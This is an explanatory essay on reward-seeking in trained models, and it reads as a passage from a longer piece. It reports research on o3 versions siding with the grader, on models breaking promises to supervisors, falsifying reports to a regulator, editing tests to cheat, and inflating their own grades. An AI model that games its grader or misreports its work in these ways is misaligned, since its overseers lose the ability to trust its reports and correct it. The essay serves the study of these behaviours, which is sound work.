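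The SmartVault could game a probe without any further training, because it searches for plans that score well. Suppose the probe wrongly approves one tampering plan in 1,000, and its errors on different plans are independent. If the search considers ten tampering plans, the chance that the probe approves at least one is about 1%. With 1,000 plans it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is more than 99.99%. If honest guarding keeps the diamond with probability 0.9 and the probe gives a tampering plan a score of 1, the AI will choose the tampering plan, even though the predictor represents the theft correctly, because the goal depends only on what the probe reads from the predictor.

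## Trained language models: do they pursue the task or the grade?

The SmartVault is imaginary, but companies already train language models with graders that can be wrong. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes a program, an automatic grader runs tests on it, and training strengthens whatever produced a high score. The trained model may aim to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader will score highly. As with the apricot and the button, both models earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

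*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could later tamper with their own reward. This behavior doesn't show what a model is aiming at, because a model can learn a trick that earns reward without having any concept of reward. More recent models sometimes write explicitly about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was told to give a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

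A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In tests designed to bring out such behavior, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore defines reward-seeking as the degree to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes the model's behavior.

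### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

The simplest way to change these beliefs would be to state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things, but capable models often recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so a model that cares only about its grade could pass the test.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs before the test began. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a fictional world where the belief was true. In one of these worlds, OpenAI's grader scores programs higher if they build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension than if they use a loop. The researchers then trained o3 to predict the text of the documents, much as developers first train a model on ordinary text.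 The documents describe what the grader rewards but include no examples of a model acting on that information, because o3 might simply have copied them.

If a model starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, that alone doesn't show it is trying to please the grader. It may have concluded that users like them too, and be writing them to please the users. In a similar case from an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing them.

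The researchers therefore instilled two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy writes in style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

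A model that always sides with the grader scores 1, and one that always sides with the users scores −1. A model that wants only working code and ignores everyone's taste scores 0. (For averages, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.)

This design separates a goal about the task from a goal about the grade. Ordinary training data can't do this because, as with the reward button, no set of rewards can rule out a goal about the grade. Højmark and colleagues keep the rewards the same and change the model's beliefs until the two goals require different code. The model gets no reward for its choice in the test, so the test doesn't train it to give a particular answer.

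### Early and late in one training run

They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a run that trained the model for capability only. None had received safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The researchers set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs, three matters of coding style and two directions.

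On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the conflict was with the users, the leadership or the law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems and a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on a test of moral dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

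Loops and comprehensions are harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish its work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
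|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early version's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The late version did not behave like a model that aimed only to finish its work, which would have broken the promise equally often under both beliefs. Nor did it behave like a model that aimed to please the leadership, which would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

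Before it was trained on any of the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore barely changed its behavior, while believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. This is somewhat encouraging, but it also means that the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader was checking.

### How far to trust the measurement

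To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this mostly to that copy's training, since the original model already favored the grader.

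They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. With comprehensions as the style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less from the training. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

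Højmark and colleagues examined whether the later versions of o3 simply remembered the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the change. The steady gaps between the other parties are not enough to rule out better memory, because a preference that starts near zero stays near zero however well the model remembers what each party wants.

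They are more cautious about how far the result extends. It comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short, simple tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so if it finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not seek reward, or the documents may have failed to work.

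In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Together, the two studies show at most that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but may not always do so.

The measure also does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would follow the grader in these tests, and the second could have almost any final goal, including one about diamonds.

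According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Fable 5 internally represents more exploitable environments differently from less exploitable ones, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and reduced the reward it earned.

### When the model grades itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting gave models direct control of the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

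- In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition. Overconfidence therefore accounted for more than half of the inflation, and the link to reward added the remaining 0.37 or so.

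Grade inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating their grades sooner when a task is ambiguous. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn both to do the task and to inflate its grades.

These results fit the theory of the delusion box, but they are weak evidence of what the models were aiming at. In the selfgrade condition, the reward didn't depend on the summary, so it did nothing to keep the summaries good. A model that had only learned to write a high number would have produced the same data as one that understood where its reward came from. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling the trained model that its grades no longer count and checking whether it still inflates them.

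Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried a looser setup in what he calls mostly a toy project. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and training reinforced the answers it rated highly. The model was also rewarded for giving a valid rating, but not for giving a high one. Sixty runs began with the same model and prompts but had no common target, because nothing outside the model checked the ratings. All ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and one began announcing that its answer deserved full marks.

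### An agent that missed both the task and the reward

An agent can tamper without having the goal of maximizing reward, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) provides an example. The agents are small networks in a grid world, not language models. In the main task, an agent earns up to 1 point for picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal square.

The agent also has three "needs", for exploring, grasping things and opening doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the matching activity reduces it. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. At each step the agent earns the amount by which the drive falls. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

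$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75,$$

because every intermediate term cancels and the drive can't be negative. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this as a safer target, since no trick can earn more than a fixed amount.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. In a second task, the count fell from 20 out of 20 to zero.

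This behavior did not maximize reward. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, while one that resets its needs once or twice and then solves the task earns at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their choices stayed close to random, and at the slower rate of need growth they pressed the reset less often than chance. They had failed to learn, probably because an agent whose needs are already close to zero gains almost nothing from picking up the key or opening the door, and so misses the small rewards from which other agents learned the route.

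Penalizing each reset changed the outcome. With a penalty of 0.01 points, the agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 points, they learned it in all 20. Metoyer had predicted that a 0.1-point penalty would be too small to help. This was one of 9 registered hypotheses, out of 23, that the results did not support.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

If reinforcement learning does sometimes produce reward-seekers, developers would like to know when. The basic idea comes from evolutionary biology, where the Price equation relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it goes along with reproductive success. In training, reward plays the part of reproductive success. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers shows some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and that the average reward is $r_1$ with the trait and $r_0$ without it. The covariance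 between trait and reward is then

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0),$$

and in the simplest case the trait spreads at a rate proportional to this. If 10% of answers show the trait and earn 0.8 instead of 0.7, the covariance is 0.009. At 50% it would be 0.025, so the trait spreads faster as it becomes more common, until most answers have it. If no answer shows the trait, it can't spread at all.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait does not cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple simulated learner whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became less common.

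In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Variety in the training tasks may create one such pressure. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

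For example, suppose that training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn a method specific to each kind. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts for each. In both cases, the model can use all 10,000 attempts to get better at working out what the grader rewards, provided that what it learns about one grader helps it with the next.

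The post bases its hypothesis on a toy model of training in which every answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the learner can become equally good at the tasks either way. If reasoning about reward gives an initial advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do, then adding more kinds of task makes it dominant even when it starts out rare. The author describes several of the assumptions as unrealistic, including that what a model learns about a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help it when it does reason about reward.

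Readers of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of trying to do what the user asked. Training on varied tasks therefore favors general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't by itself favor pleasing the grader over helping the user. It favors pleasing the grader only if the grader's verdict differs from what the user wants, as Christiano argued in reply to Turner, or if thinking about the grader helps the model learn faster.

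The o3 results do not test this hypothesis, because the later versions had received more training but not necessarily more varied training. To test it, researchers could train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, using the same amount of compute for each, and measure how strongly each copy follows its grader.

### Approval is also a fact about the world

Even a model whose only goal is a high grade would not necessarily have an observation-based goal. A separate program computes the grade after the model has finished. Usually, training software then uses the grade to adjust the network, and the model never receives it as input. The grade is therefore a latent variable for the model, just as the diamond's position is for the machine with the camera.

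In the promise test, the late version of o3 was shown no score and had to infer what the grader would reward from documents it had learned earlier. If it was pursuing the grader's approval, it was trying to bring about something outside itself that it might never observe. In the apricot example, such a model aims at the finger on the button. Its developers don't want it to have this goal, but the goal is still about the world, so reward-seeking models do not support the collapse claim.

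It is less clear which fact about the world the model would be pursuing. *Physics of RL* lists several possibilities: what the grader wants, what will change the model's weights, or what number is in a particular place in memory. Training tends to favor all of these equally, since they normally go together. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training would select for, without singling it out as the one that would emerge. Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, reports that models look for a literal grader in some environments and in others reason more loosely about what kind of grader is likely. They don't seem to have a particular person in mind.

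The difference between pursuing the task and pursuing the grade matters after training, when there may be no grader. If there is none, a model that still wants the grader's approval is like Wentworth's person who cares about ghosts. It might behave well by doing what a good grader would reward if there were one. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, nothing would tie its behavior to what its developers intended.

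A further experiment could distinguish a goal of getting a good verdict from a goal of seeing one. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents saying that it will see a score after each task, but that the grader's real verdict goes into a separate record it will never see. One copy would also learn that loops get better verdicts in the record and comprehensions get better displayed scores, and the other would learn the reverse.

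| What the model pursues | Record favors loops, display favors comprehensions | Record favors comprehensions, display favors loops |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's real verdict | Loops | Comprehensions |
| The sight of a high score | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Working code | No change in style | No change in style |

Højmark and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their documents contrast the grader with users, leadership and law, but never contrast the grader's verdict with what the model would see of it. The other two experiments couldn't have separated these goals. In Africa and Ting's selfgrade condition, the number the model writes is the reward. Metoyer's agents can see their needs, and the program computes part of their reward from the same needs, so resetting the needs changes both what the agents see and their reward.

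The experiment would work best on a model that often saw its results during training, as coding models do when they run tests and read the output. A model that had never seen a score would have had little opportunity to develop the goal of seeing one.
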